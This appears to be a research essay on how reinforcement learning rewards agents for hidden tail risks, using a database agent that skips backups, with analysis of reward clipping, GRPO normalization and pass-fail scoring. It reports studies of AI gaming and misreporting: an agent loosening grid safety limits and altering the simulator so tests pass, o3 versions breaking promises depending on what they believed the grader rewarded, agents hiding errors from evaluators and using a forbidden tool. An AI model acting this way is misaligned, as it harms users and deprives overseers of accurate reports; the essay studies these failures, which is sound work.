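The second term covers traits whose score can change during an update, such as patterns of activity inside the model. It is zero for skipped backups, because an output that skips the backup counts as skipping it under any version of the policy. Suppose the agent skips the backup in 20% of jobs, and an update makes each of those outputs 1.2 times as likely and every other output 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the agent now skips the backup in 24% of jobs.

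Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits spread under natural selection. Outputs with the trait become more likely if they tended to earn more reward, whatever the agent's reasons for producing them, because the equation has no term for those reasons.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, supposedly from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect when the training suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, no better than guessing among four options. The equation accounted for the changes to within about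 three percentage points.

The reward had no term for the suggestions, yet the models learned to rely on them, presumably because doing so raised their average reward. This is good evidence that a shortcut can spread this way, but weaker evidence about tail risk, because wrong suggestions were common in training and each made the model miss only one question. The equation also explains a change after it has happened and cannot by itself predict the next one.

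The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further toward forecasting, using a related equation from population genetics. Its predictions depend on how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning begins and how much reward it earns relative to the alternatives. In the report's formula for the reward itself, reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. The model's developers fitted one constant on a single run, then used this formula to predict gains in the separate components of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

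If differences in reward drive learning, a disaster that never occurs in any attempt has no effect on what the agent learns. Training can also reinforce only behavior that the agent already tries. It can't reinforce skipping backups if the agent never skips one, and if the agent always skips them, there are no careful attempts to favor, however many accidents occur. The argument that true rewards select against tail selling therefore assumes that the agent at least sometimes does the job properly.

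### Agents that do not want money

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentive design applies to AI agents. Pay-for-performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes a line from an earlier law article, "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might one day make agents care about their own finances, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse by creating the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control.

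This objection is fair when applied to offering a finished AI agent a bonus, but weaker when applied to rewards in training. A bonus motivates a manager because she wants the money and expects to get it if she does well. A training reward takes effect after the action, when the algorithm uses it to adjust the policy's parameters. If quick jobs earn more, the policy gets quicker, whether or not it wants anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward.

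Experiments by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI also suggest that some models come to respond to what they take the reward to be. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

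| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so on this task the later version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. An agent that acts on what it expects a grader to reward can respond to incentives even after training, though none of this means that o3 cares about money.

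Reward-seeking could reduce tail risk or increase it. A policy that has only learned a habit of skipping backups will not react to a penalty it has never incurred. A reward-seeking policy might avoid the disaster after a warning alone. But it might also skip the backup whenever it judged that the grader would not count the damage, which would make it much more like Foster and Young's con artist.

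Kolt's second objection is that incentives address the wrong problem. He argues that human agents do harm when their motives are bad, but AI agents often do harm because they are not competent enough, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. The skipped backup does not fit this description well, because the agent does each job successfully, and faster than a careful agent would. Making the agent more skilled at the job would not obviously stop it from skipping the backup.

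### Catastrophe from too much competence

Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from extraordinary competence, which is almost the reverse of Kolt's second point. The agent in their model knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy that scores highest on a fixed, outcome-based reward. That reward only approximates what the designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines. The first is the best an agent could do if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a supremely capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. This is likely to be far worse, because the agent might rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to human interests. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold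 *V*† between the two baselines.

Their main theorem says how much information the reward must contain about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) · *D*(*V*† ‖ ε)

Here *I* is the information in bits. *p* is the chance of success, averaged over the environments the agent might face, for the outcome that a capable agent could most reliably bring about. ε is the average value achieved with an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, here those of two yes-or-no events with probabilities *V*† and ε.

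The first factor is large because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward must also identify many alternatives. In Marklund and colleagues' coding example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and there might be millions or billions of alternatives to list.

The bound is much smaller under less extreme assumptions. If *p* is one in a million, *V*† is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The bound grows in proportion to 1/*p*, so it becomes prohibitive if even a capable agent would almost never manage to bring about any particular outcome. It also grows as ε shrinks, but much more slowly. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, where similar outcomes can share a value, but they leave a fuller treatment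 for later work.

Their example of a catastrophe is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

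Loosening the safety limits takes on hidden tail risk, because the company gets fewer small outages now in return for some chance of a huge blackout. An agent doesn't need superhuman ability to do this, since anyone with access to the settings could change a number. Foster and Young also point out that a mimic can copy a skilled manager's returns "without having the slightest idea" how she produces them. The database agent has even less to do, because it only has to leave out a step.

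The fault also differs between the two arguments. In the theorem, the reward doesn't match what the designer values, and a capable agent finds the outcomes where the mismatch is greatest. In the skipped-backups case, the reward may be correct for every job in the training run and still reinforce skipping backups, because no accident happened during the run.

Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than the harmless baseline, even if its reward contains little information about the designer's wishes. They suggest that developers keep the policy close to the initial model or stop training early. Either measure would slow the spread of skipped backups if the initial model usually made backups, but would not help much if that model was already careless about them. A more capable agent might be safer if it found a quicker way to make backups.

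Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often stop training a system before deploying it, so the deployed system no longer explicitly optimizes anything. It is an open question whether such a system would still behave like the agent in their theorem. Either way, it can still take hidden tail risks, because a fixed habit of skipping backups is dangerous even if the system is no longer optimizing.

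### Screening among developers

Although a policy cannot refuse a contract, the company that trained it can. The separation problem therefore arises again, with developers in place of fund managers, when a customer chooses among several developers' models based on their track records. Each developer has other potential customers, can lose no more than it owns, and may know things about its model that the customer does not.

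In Foster and Young's version of the used-car market, every car is one of a kind and its engine is locked in a black box. The locked engine reasonably describes a model that customers can use but not examine. The rest of the comparison fits less well. Building a competitive model is expensive, so mimics cannot easily enter the market in large numbers, although an established developer can save money by neglecting rare failures. Unlike the cars, copies of a model are alike, so customers can learn from one another's accidents if they report them. But one flaw can also hurt many customers at once, and the developer would then have to compensate them all at the same time.

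Suppose two developers offer agents to maintain a hospital group's databases, and each agent has done 50,000 jobs without losing any data. One agent makes backups, while the other skips them, so it finishes sooner but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying vital data on each job. The agent that skips backups would have a 61% chance of completing 50,000 jobs without losing data. If the hospitals choose by results, they will choose this faster agent, which has a 39% chance of destroying vital data at least once over the next 50,000 jobs. If the damage comes to $500 million and the developer has only $20 million, the hospitals will recover at most 4% of their loss.

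They could ask for the $20 million as a deposit, with the fee payable only if the year passes without a disaster. In Foster and Young's argument this fails, because the skilled manager could have used her skill to make the deposit grow. A careful developer is good at building reliable agents, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at investing cash. Suppose either developer could earn 5 percentage points more on the money than the escrow account pays, and ignore the cost of the work itself. If the careful developer's agent is sure to avoid a disaster, the developer will accept any fee above $1 million. The careless developer risks losing its deposit, so it would want at least $14.6 million. A fee between those amounts would attract only the careful developer. The two minimum fees would be equal only if the careful developer could earn about 73% on its deposit in a year.

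So the screening problem does return, but in a weaker form than for fund managers. A deposit can separate careful developers from careless ones if the careful ones couldn't earn much more by using the money elsewhere and the careless ones know their agents are risky. The second condition may be harder to meet. A developer that trained its agent on outcomes and saw no accidents may believe the agent is safe, and it will put down the deposit as readily as a careful rival. If customers choose by speed and clean records, that developer will also win business, and competitors may copy its methods before the first disaster.

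## Disasters missing from the training data

A developer may see no disasters in training even if the agent risks causing one. The disaster may never have happened during the run. It may have happened after the developer computed the reward, for example if the agent corrupted a file that nobody opened until the annual audit. Or it may have happened during an episode, but somewhere the evaluator (the person or program that assigns the reward) was not looking.

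Disasters that are rare, hidden from the evaluator, or slow to appear need different remedies. More training episodes will eventually include a disaster that is only rare, but they don't help with damage the evaluator can't see, however often it occurs. When losses come late, the reward should be delayed until they can be counted. *RLHS* (2025) similarly distinguishes what an evaluator cannot observe during an interaction from what happens to the user afterward.

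### A shortcut that loses on average

Suppose skipping a backup earns the database agent an extra reward of 1 per episode. In one episode out of 10,000, a change destroys data that the agent cannot restore, and it loses 20,000 in reward. On average, skipping backups earns 1 − 2 = −1 per episode, so the agent should make them.

The chance of no disaster in *n* episodes is 0.9999ⁿ. The table's last column gives the chance that the shortcut has a positive average in the training record and so looks profitable.

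| Episodes in which the agent skips the backup | Chance of no disaster | Chance that skipping looks profitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

At 30,000 episodes, the last two columns differ because a single disaster subtracts only 20,000, which is less than the agent has gained by then. At 5,000 episodes, the recorded average is never close to the true average of −1. It is +1 if there was no disaster, −3 if there was one and −7 if there were two. These figures average out to −1 over many training runs, but the developer usually has only one run to look at.

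The table is also optimistic because it counts only episodes in which the agent takes the shortcut. An agent that skips the backup in a tenth of its jobs takes the shortcut 3,000 times in 30,000 jobs, and has a 74% chance of never encountering the disaster. Its chance of encountering the disaster in a given job rises only after it has started to skip the backup more often.

Choosing among several agents makes the problem worse. If a developer trains ten agents that always skip backups, each for 5,000 episodes, at least one will almost certainly finish training without a disaster. That agent will have the highest score, so the developer will keep it.

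### Why a larger penalty does not help

Increasing the penalty does not change what an agent learns from a run with no disasters. If the penalty for losing the data were 20 million, skipping backups would lose 1,999 per episode on average. But 61% of runs of 5,000 episodes would still have no disaster, and in those runs the agent would learn from the same 5,000 rewards of +1 as before.

The penalty does matter once the disaster occurs. In a run of 30,000 episodes, raising it to 20 million makes one disaster enough for skipping to look bad. This reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion from 20% to 5%. No penalty can reduce it further, because 5% is the chance that the run contains no disaster. To get below that, the developer needs more episodes or a way to make the disaster happen on purpose.

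### How many clean trials are enough

A simple rule says how much a clean record proves. Suppose an agent has done *n* jobs without a disaster, and let *p* be the unknown chance of a disaster on each job. If the jobs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

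For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 5,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 in 5,000, six times the true rate in the example. At that rate, skipping backups would lose an average of 11 per episode. The clean record is compatible with any average from a gain of 1 to a loss of 11 per episode. Skipping backups is better on average only if disasters occur less than once in 20,000 episodes, and establishing that would take 60,000 clean episodes.

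If the disaster is bad enough, the developer may want to be sure that it happens less than once in a million jobs. That takes 3 million jobs without a disaster. At ten minutes a job, one agent would need 57 years, and a thousand copies working in parallel would need three weeks. If one disaster occurred, the developer would need about 4.7 million jobs in total to establish the same bound.

The rule behind the three-week figure assumes that the test jobs resemble the real ones. If every database in the training environment has a spare copy, the chance of losing data there is zero, and even a large number of clean jobs can't show what will happen to a database without one.

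Fixing failures as they turn up may also do little to reduce the overall risk. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ways of causing a disaster, each with a probability of one in a million per job. Together they cause a disaster about once in 1,000 jobs, so a test of 10,000 jobs reveals about ten of these ways. If the developer fixes all ten, 990 remain and the overall rate drops by 1%. Extreme value methods, which extrapolate from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones, can sometimes reduce the amount of data needed, but data on ordinary delays is of little use for estimating how often a database is lost.

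Research on learning algorithms has reached similar conclusions about training itself. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, considered an agent that maximizes the worst result that could follow from its actions. It learns from a simulator that it can query about any action in any situation, which is easier than waiting for the situation to arise. The number of queries it needs is roughly proportional to

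*SA*/*p*ₘᵢₙ

where *S* is the number of possible situations, *A* the number of actions and *p*ₘᵢₙ the smallest probability of any outcome that can happen at all. Deng and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems of this kind. With 1,000 situations, ten actions and an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance, the formula gives ten billion queries.

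The standard bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning do not contain *p*ₘᵢₙ. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and in that range a one-in-a-million event barely changes the average. A developer could fit the backup example into the same range by dividing every reward by 20,000. But the difference between a profitable shortcut and a losing one would shrink by the same factor, and the amount of data needed grows with the square of the required precision.

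Giving bad outcomes more weight in the objective tends to require more data. Deng and colleagues also studied conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst x% of cases, applied at every step. Reducing x from 5 to 0.1 raises their lower bound on the data needed about 50-fold and their upper bound 2,500-fold. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) shows that when the objective weights bad outcomes exponentially, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent has to plan.

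Robust learning, in which the agent prepares for the worst probabilities within some distance of its estimates, has a similar problem. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that a single very small transition probability can slow learning considerably. These worst-case results all rule out a general-purpose algorithm that learns about rare disasters from little data, though many real tasks will be easier.

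### What the learner stops trying

The calculations so far treat the number of trials as fixed in advance. In practice, a learner tries an option more often if it has worked well. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. A learner keeps trying an option that starts well, so it finds out if the option is worse than it looked, but it drops an option that starts badly and never finds out if that option was better.

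*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias arises even when the learner does not give up completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. After a first average of +1, the ten extra draws bring the expected overall average down to 1/6, but after a first average of −1, the one extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners have a negative final average. Denrell proves that the mean across learners is too low for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression leads to more sampling.

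This bias can either protect against tail selling or encourage it. An agent that skips backups gets good results at first, so it keeps skipping them and will experience the disaster if training lasts long enough. It may then avoid the shortcut for good, which in this case is the right lesson. But if the server happens to be busy the first few times an agent makes backups, the agent may stop making them before it can learn that they usually take only a few minutes.

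Training may also end before the disaster occurs. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) models a learner choosing between a sure thing and a gamble with the same average payoff. The learner comes to prefer the sure thing if the gamble's payoffs are symmetric, but can come to prefer the gamble if its rare outcome is the bad one. The backup example is an extreme case, because the shortcut looks better than it is in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000.

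The model also implies that a learner takes more risks if it can see the payoffs of options it did not choose. So an agent that had gone back to making backups after losing a database might start skipping them again if the developer also trained it on logs from agents that had skipped backups and lost nothing.

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely are less prone to the hot stove effect, but they also take longer to abandon options that really are bad. Slower learning gives a hidden disaster more time to appear, but only if the agent keeps trying both options.

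### How people learn about rare events

The evidence for the hot stove effect in people is mixed. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that other studies found a weak effect. There is firmer evidence that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

*The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* describes a design that many of these experiments take from a 2004 paper by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues. A participant sees two options on a screen, each with one or two possible outcomes, but isn't told what the outcomes are or how likely they are. Clicking on an option reveals one outcome drawn at random, and the participant can sample both options before making a final choice. Researchers usually compare these participants with people who read a full description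 of the outcomes and probabilities. People who read the description tend to give rare events too much weight, which is the opposite of the error that sampling produces.

One reason is that small samples often miss rare events, as *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search* points out for an outcome with a 10% chance. A participant who draws five times has a 59% chance of never seeing that outcome, and one who draws ten times has a 35% chance.

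But people also seem to underweight rare events they have seen. In *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?*, researchers calculated each option's average payoff from the outcomes each participant had actually drawn. Even after this adjustment, participants took more risks when the rare outcome was bad. The odds of choosing the risky option were only 0.6 times as high when it was good.

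People underweight a rare event somewhat less if it is memorable. The experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found less underweighting when the rare outcome was also extreme, though rarity had the larger effect. Extremeness doesn't reduce underweighting for someone who has never seen the event.

These results apply more to developers than to their agents. A training algorithm weights rewards in its own way, and there is no reason to expect its weighting to match people's. But an engineer who approves an agent after watching it complete twenty jobs without trouble is in much the same position as the participants, except that the bad outcome is far rarer than 10%.

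### Damage the evaluator does not see

Now suppose the disaster does happen in training, but the evaluator reads only a log that looks the same whether or not the data survived. In a million episodes without backups, the agent would destroy the data about a hundred times and still earn its extra reward of 1 every time. Deducting 2 points from every clean log to allow for hidden damage wouldn't remove the incentive to skip backups. A careful agent also produces clean logs and would lose the same 2 points, so skipping the backup would still earn 1 more than making it.

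In the simplest version of this problem, the agent gets no reward signal for some of its actions. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) builds on a model of such cases that Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2024. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. The agent's situation and action determine its reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the numerical reward or only a symbol meaning "unobservable". Hidden rewards still count toward the total the agent should maximize. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same.

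Some of these problems cannot be solved from the rewards alone. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if some policy is best under every reward function that fits everything the agent could ever observe. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether its policy is the right one. The backup example would be unsolvable if the evaluator gave no score to any job without a backup, because the agent could not tell whether losing data carried a penalty of 20,000 or no penalty at all.

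Even when the agent could find out, it may not do so if getting the information carries a penalty. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent has to press a button, which carries a small penalty, before it can see what two coins are worth. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they treat an untested option as good until results show otherwise. An optimistic agent values both coins equally highly, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button and never learns that the other is worth more.

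Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested how agents behave when they can't observe some of their rewards. A simulated robot watered plants in a room, gaining a point for watering a dry plant and losing one for watering a plant that was already wet. It observed these rewards only in the left half of the room. Although the problem is formally unsolvable, the robot learned to water plants properly in both halves by generalizing from the plants on the left to those on the right. The researchers then put cacti in the right half and subtracted a point each time the robot watered one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants because it never observed the penalty.

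They also tried a more cautious method, in which they trained 500 separate models to predict the reward from the same visible examples and had the robot plan for the most pessimistic of ten models drawn at random. They placed several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. The ordinary robot watered one of these about four times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, without neglecting the familiar plants.

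The method works because the models' predictions differ for unfamiliar objects. If a database that nobody can restore looks just like the ones in training, the models will all predict that skipping the backup is fine. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* adopts a blunter rule, under which the agent assumes the worst about any action whose reward is still unknown after enough exploration. That would stop the agent from skipping backups that nobody can check, but also from doing many harmless things.

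A missing reward at least shows that information is missing. An evaluator who gives a confident score after seeing only part of what happened can do more harm. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind that people prefer. In the model by Lang and colleagues, evaluators see only part of what the agent did, form a belief about the rest, and judge by what they believe. The returns they think they are getting are then related to the true returns by

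*J*ₒbₛ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Here *J* is the policy's true average return and *J*ₒbₛ is the average return as it appears to the evaluators. *E*⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate the return, and *E*⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Training maximizes *J*ₒbₛ. If it produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, then *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger for that policy than for the best one. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the evaluators overestimate the new policy more, although their definition does not require any intent to deceive. They call it overjustification when the evaluators underestimate the new policy less, which means the agent is giving up real value to make its good work visible.

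In one example, an assistant installs graphics software and can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation does not appear in the log, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent never tried it or failed and hid the error. An evaluator who rarely suspects hiding will prefer a log with no entry for the installation to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In simulations, the agent switched to normal logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

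That is a tiny environment with a simulated evaluator, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is. The effect also occurs in language models. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding only final answers in a search task raised three small models' use of a forbidden tool from under 1% to nearly 100%.

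Developers can partly correct for evaluators' limited view if they know what the evaluators can see and what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Standard training never found the best policy, but the corrected version found it in three cases, one of which they attributed to luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices contain no information about which is better, so collecting more of them would not help.

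*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further. In one example, an evaluator approves of a robot hand that is only in front of a ball. If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, it can treat the approval as approval of grasping. With hidden tail risk, the developer may know no more than the evaluator. If neither knows that the agent skips backups, the developer can't identify a mistaken belief to correct for.

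## Reward scales that cap the loss

A developer who runs enough episodes will eventually see even a rare disaster, but what the agent learns from it depends on how much of the loss reaches the training algorithm. Developers often rescale or simplify rewards first, usually to keep training stable, and several common methods limit how much one disaster can lower the reward. The agent then has limited liability during training as well as afterward, and running more episodes does not fix this.

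### Clipping

The most direct method is to clip the reward. The training code replaces each reward *r* with

*r*′ = max(−*c*, min(*r*, *c*))

so that no reward counts for more than *c* in either direction. In the backup example, skipping the backup gains 1 and loses 20,000 once in 10,000 episodes, for an average of −1. If the code clips the loss to 100, the average becomes 1 − 100/10,000 = +0.99. Skipping backups is now the right choice as far as the reward is concerned, and extra data only makes the algorithm surer of it. In 100,000 episodes without backups, the agent would destroy data about ten times. With the full loss, a record that long makes skipping look profitable only 3% of the time. With the clipped loss, it would take a thousand disasters to make skipping look bad.

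Clipping does no harm if the limit *c* is high enough. A shortcut that gains *g* and causes a disaster with probability *p* still has negative expected reward if *c* is greater than *g*/*p*, which is 10,000 here. But the limit has to rise as the disaster gets rarer, and a developer who has never seen the disaster does not know *p*.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an agent could exploit clipping even without rare events. Its method rewards an agent at each step for meeting the task's required conditions, and clips large step losses to 0.3. An agent can gain a net 0.3 by breaking a condition on which others depend and then repairing it, even though this leaves the task where it started. The clipped penalty for the break is smaller than the combined rewards for the repair, which arrive in several small steps. Clipping took effect on 0.4%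 to 5.2% of turns.

In recent work on language models, "clipping" more often refers to the update than to the reward. It limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. This leaves the reward intact but can still reduce the effect of a disaster on training. If the code limits the total size of each update, a batch with an episode in which the agent loses a database changes the policy no more than any other batch that reaches the limit.

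### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes *G* attempts at the same task, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)/*s*

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *R̄* the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that in a group of *G* attempts, no advantage can be larger than √(*G* − 1), however extreme the reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports using 16 attempts per prompt in the main reinforcement learning stage, which makes the limit about 3.9.

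Suppose the database agent skips the backup in eight of 16 attempts. If no data is lost, those eight attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones get −1, so skipping earns a total of +8. If one attempt destroys the data, that attempt gets −3.9. The other 15 each get about +0.26, including the seven that also skipped the backup, so the total for skipping is about −2. A disaster occurs in about one group in 1,250, so over that many groups, skipping backups gains about 10,000 in advantage and loses about 2.

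A larger penalty would not change these figures, because the standard deviation grows with it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found the same cancellation with a reward meant to be small. Wang gave language model agents a bonus for predicting their next observation during simulated household tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus accounted for much of the difference in their rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to the size of a full reward. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Varying the bonus over a tenfold range made no difference, but removing the division alone restored the success rate of agents trained without the bonus.

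Some methods divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives formulas for the difference. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation makes the squared advantages in every group add up to the same total, so a group in which one attempt destroyed a database gets no more weight than a group in which one attempt was a second faster. But dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards vary more.

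This helps only if most batches contain a disaster. If half the attempts in each batch of 10,000 skip backups, about 61% of batches contain no disaster. In those batches, the attempts that skip backups have a total advantage of 5,000. In a batch with one disaster, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 200, and their total advantage is only about −38. Batches would need more than 100,000 attempts each before the average effect discouraged skipping.

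### Ending the episode and discounting later losses

Developers often end an episode when the agent fails. In many simulated walking tasks, for example, the episode stops when the robot falls over. If failure happens at step τ, the total reward is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_τ

and unless the developer adds a separate penalty, the agent loses only what it could have earned in the remaining steps. Suppose an episode consists of 100 database jobs, each worth 10 points, plus 1 if the agent skips the backup. A disaster can then take away at most 1,100 points. At one disaster in 10,000 jobs, that is at most 0.11 per job, much less than the point gained by skipping the backup. If the reward were a small charge for each minute worked, ending the episode early would even be a benefit.

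Dropping unfinished episodes from training can remove the loss altogether. When NVIDIA trained a software engineering model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it excluded attempts that ran out of turns or time, including those where the evaluation timed out, because the final reward can wrongly penalize them. But if an agent damaged a system so badly that the tests never finished, the agent would receive no penalty under this rule.

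Discounting reduces rewards that come later. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the algorithm maximizes

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

so a loss *k* steps from now counts for only γᵏ of its size. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 20,000 that appears 1,000 steps after the skipped backup counts as 0.86. Skipping backups looks profitable if the damage usually takes more than 69 steps to appear, because by then the discounted loss has fallen by half. Discounting is not a cap by itself, since a penalty twice as large would still count twice as much. It becomes one if the developer also limits each reward to *c*, because the discounted total then cannot fall below −*c*/(1 − γ).

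Discounting matters less for the many language models that receive a single reward at the end of an attempt, but some training for longer exchanges uses it. In *SocialRL* (2026), for example, the advantage at each turn of a conversation is a discounted sum of later normalized rewards.

### Pass or fail

The cap that is probably most common in current training of coding agents is the score itself. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states the usual rule for software tasks, in which a program called a verifier checks the agent's final change to the code:

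*R* = 1 if the change passes, 0 otherwise

NVIDIA used a pass-fail reward of this kind for its software engineering model and hid the tests from the agent. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, describes pass-fail checks as the usual way to grade coding tasks in reinforcement learning.

A pass/fail reward gives every failure a score of 0, so destroying a database counts the same as omitting a semicolon. *SEAL* (2026) proves that GRPO is "failure-blind" under this reward, meaning it gives every failed attempt in a group the same advantage. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, for each task, several popular algorithms then maximize *h*(*t*), where *t* is the probability of passing and *h* is an increasing function. The simplest algorithm has *h*(*t*) = *t*, and GRPO is close to *h*(*t*) = arcsin √*t*. Neither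 function depends on how severe a failure is.

Suppose the database jobs have a time limit, and making a backup causes the agent to miss the limit in one job out of 100. The careful agent then passes 99% of its jobs. The agent that skips backups loses the database in one job out of 10,000, so it passes 99.99% even if the verifier detects every loss. Pass-fail training therefore favors skipping backups, because it scores a late job the same as a lost database.

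### Why a convex reward invites gambling

All these rules change how reward depends on results, and economists have worked out which forms of that dependence encourage gambling. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) consider an agent who does some work and privately sees how well it turned out. Before the principal sees the result, the agent can add any fair gamble to it, meaning one that leaves the average unchanged. The principal pays the agent according to the final result *y* and cannot take more than a fixed amount from him.

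If the work is worth *x*, a risk-neutral agent can keep it and receive *v*(*x*), where *v* is the pay for each result. Or he can gamble between a worse result *w* and a better one *z*. The most he can expect to earn is

*v*ᶜ(*x*) = max { (1 − *p*)*v*(*w*) + *p* *v*(*z*) }, subject to (1 − *p*)*w* + *pz* = *x*

On a graph of pay against results, the highest expected pay an agent can get from a fair gamble with average result *x* is the height at *x* of the highest straight line joining two points on the pay curve. The agent gains from gambling wherever the curve lies below such a line, as it does along any convex stretch, where pay rises more and more steeply. If the curve is concave everywhere, so that it never gets steeper, no fair gamble can raise the agent's expected pay.

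A pass mark creates the same incentive. Suppose an agent needs a score of at least 100 to pass, but its honest work always scores 90, so it always fails. A gamble that scores 100 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise has the same average score, but lets the agent pass nine times out of ten. If it could risk a larger loss, it could pass even more often. The average score is 90 in every row of this table.

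| Score if the gamble fails | Chance that it fails | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| −900 | 1% | 99% |
| −9,900 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| −99,900 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

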